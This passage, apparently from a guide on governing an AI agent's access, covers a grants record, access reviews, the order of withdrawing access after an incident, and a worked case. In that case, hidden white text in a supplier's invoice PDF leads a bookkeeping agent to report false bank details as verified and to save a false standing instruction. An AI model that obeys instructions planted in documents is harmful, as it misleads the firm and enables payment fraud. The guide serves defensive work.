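|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail connector | Bookkeeper | Collect invoices and send the weekly note | Agent's service account | Read; send inside the firm | 23 November | 24 May 2027 |
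| Drive connector | Bookkeeper | Check contract prices | Agent's service account | Read one shared drive | 23 November | 24 May 2027 |
| Invoice folder | Bookkeeper | Read downloads and save the comparison | Office computer's user | Read and write | 23 November | 24 May 2027 |
| Portal sign-in | Bookkeeper | Read invoice amounts | Restricted portal user | View invoices | 2 November | 22 February 2027 |
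| Weekly schedule | Bookkeeper | Start the comparison | Agent's Claude account | Start one task | 23 November | 24 May 2027 |
| Permission to create tasks | Administrator | Maintain the agent | Bookkeeper and administrator | Create and edit tasks | 23 October | 24 May 2027 |

"Last use" should come from a log or a list of past runs, because memory isn't reliable enough. Here the agent last used the portal on 2 November. Its session has probably expired, and the bookkeeper may have stopped noticing the line about it in each report. She should sign in again or remove the grant.

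An agent may have used a grant recently without needing it, since agents sometimes choose a more powerful tool than the job requires. So the reviewer still has to compare each permitted action with the purpose in the same row.

The firm should also keep a dated copy of the task's prompt and settings. Claude's session records don't include the task's name or schedule, and a saved copy makes an unexpected change easy to spot.

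The administrator reviews the record every three months, because the bookkeeper would otherwise be checking her own grants:

1. List every connector, folder, saved sign-in and scheduled task in Claude without looking at the record. Add the outside applications that the mail and drive services list as authorised.
2. Compare this list with the record, and switch off anything the record doesn't contain until someone can explain it.
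3. Test one permitted and one forbidden action for each grant.
4. Look for grants with no recent use, and remove any that the owner can't justify.
5. Count the paths from untrusted content to an outward action again.
6. Ask the owner of each remaining grant to confirm it and set a new end date.

Reviewing access from the live settings takes longer than working from the record, but the record includes only the grants that somebody remembered to write down.

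### Changes that need a review at once

Some changes can't wait three months, because they make the previous review out of date:

| Change | Why the last review no longer holds | Where the firm can notice it |
|---|---|---|
| A connector gains tools | The reviewer saw a shorter list of actions | The connector's list of tools |
| Someone adds a folder | The reviewer didn't consider the files in it | OpenTelemetry events, which include folder paths even without content capture |
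| A sign-in persists after a task | Later tasks can use the same account | The cookies in the agent's browser |
| Someone creates a trigger | The agent may run when nobody is watching | OpenAI's logs, or Claude's "Scheduled" page |
| Someone switches off an approval | Actions go ahead that a person used to check | OpenAI's record of changes, or OpenTelemetry events that show automatic approval |
| The owner leaves | Nobody is responsible for the grant | The firm's own procedure for leavers |

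Several of these changes do not appear in the logs described above, so the firm also needs a rule that anyone who makes such a change tells the administrator the same day.

A service account makes the owner's departure easier to miss. When an employee leaves, the firm normally closes her personal accounts, and grants that depend on them eventually stop working. A service account stays open, so the agent that uses it keeps working. Before the bookkeeper leaves, someone else has to take over the grants listed under her name in the record, or the administrator should end them.

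On Claude's Team and Enterprise plans, administrators can decide whether members may skip approval for connector tools that write data. The setting, "Allow 'Always allow' for connector tools", is off by default. If it has been turned on, turning it off makes Cowork ignore all the approvals members saved for those tools, including any they have forgotten.

### The order of withdrawal

After an incident, the firm should withdraw access in an order that first stops the agent and then removes what it could use. No step does the work of the next:

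1. **Pause every trigger.** This prevents new runs, but a run that has already started may continue.
2. **Stop running sessions.** Tightening the settings isn't enough, because some changes, such as new network limits, don't reach a session in progress. Stopping a session leaves its tokens valid, so another task or a thief could still use them.
3. **Revoke the tokens at the mail and drive services.** Disconnecting a connector in the agent product may leave the provider's consent in place. Revoking a token doesn't sign out a browser, because the browser uses a cookie instead.
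4. **End the browser sessions.** The website has to do this in case someone has copied the cookie. The agent can still open files on the computer.
5. **Remove the folder grants.** The agent can't open any more files there, but its earlier changes remain.
6. **Look for anything left behind.** This includes altered memory or standing instructions, new agents and schedules, and forwarding rules in the mailbox. The mail service applies a forwarding rule by itself, so the rule can keep sending messages to an attacker after the firm has completed the first five steps.

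If somebody has stolen a token, as in the Vercel breach, the third step comes first, because the thief can use the token even when the agent isn't running. Pausing the agent's schedule first would only waste time.

The firm should pause tasks and stop sessions without deleting them, because deletion can destroy the evidence. With Claude Tag, even removing a channel deletes its transcripts, so an administrator has to export them first. Administrators can unpublish an OpenAI agent, and builders can republish an earlier version if someone has tampered with the instructions. Republishing restores the instructions but doesn't retrieve any data the agent has sent out.

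### The false bank details

The bookkeeper pauses the Monday task as soon as she has spoken to the supplier. She finds no other tasks on the "Scheduled" page. The run ended at 7:10, but she had asked a follow-up question in the same session, so she stops the session too.

The administrator revokes the agent's tokens at the mail and drive services, ends its portal session and changes the restricted portal user's password. Before disconnecting the invoice folder, he copies it to a drive the agent has never had access to.

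They then open the past run in Claude and see that the agent took the bank details from one supplier's PDF. The mail service's log lists only one message from the agent that morning, the note to the bookkeeper. The task's prompt matches the firm's saved copy. In the original PDF, they find a line of white text instructing AI tools to report the new account as verified.

The standing instructions for the invoice folder also have a new line, saved at 7:04, that says the firm has confirmed the supplier's new account. None of the first five steps would have removed this line, so the agent would have read it again once the firm reconnected the folder. They find no forwarding rules. The agent's token probably couldn't have created one, because its scopes covered only reading and sending, but checking takes a minute.

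The administrator saves a copy of the altered instructions, deletes the false line and restores the comparison sheet from a backup. He reconnects the drive, the mailbox, the folder and the portal one at a time, with new tokens and a new sign-in, and updates the record. The bookkeeper then starts the task by hand and watches all of it before she turns the schedule back on.
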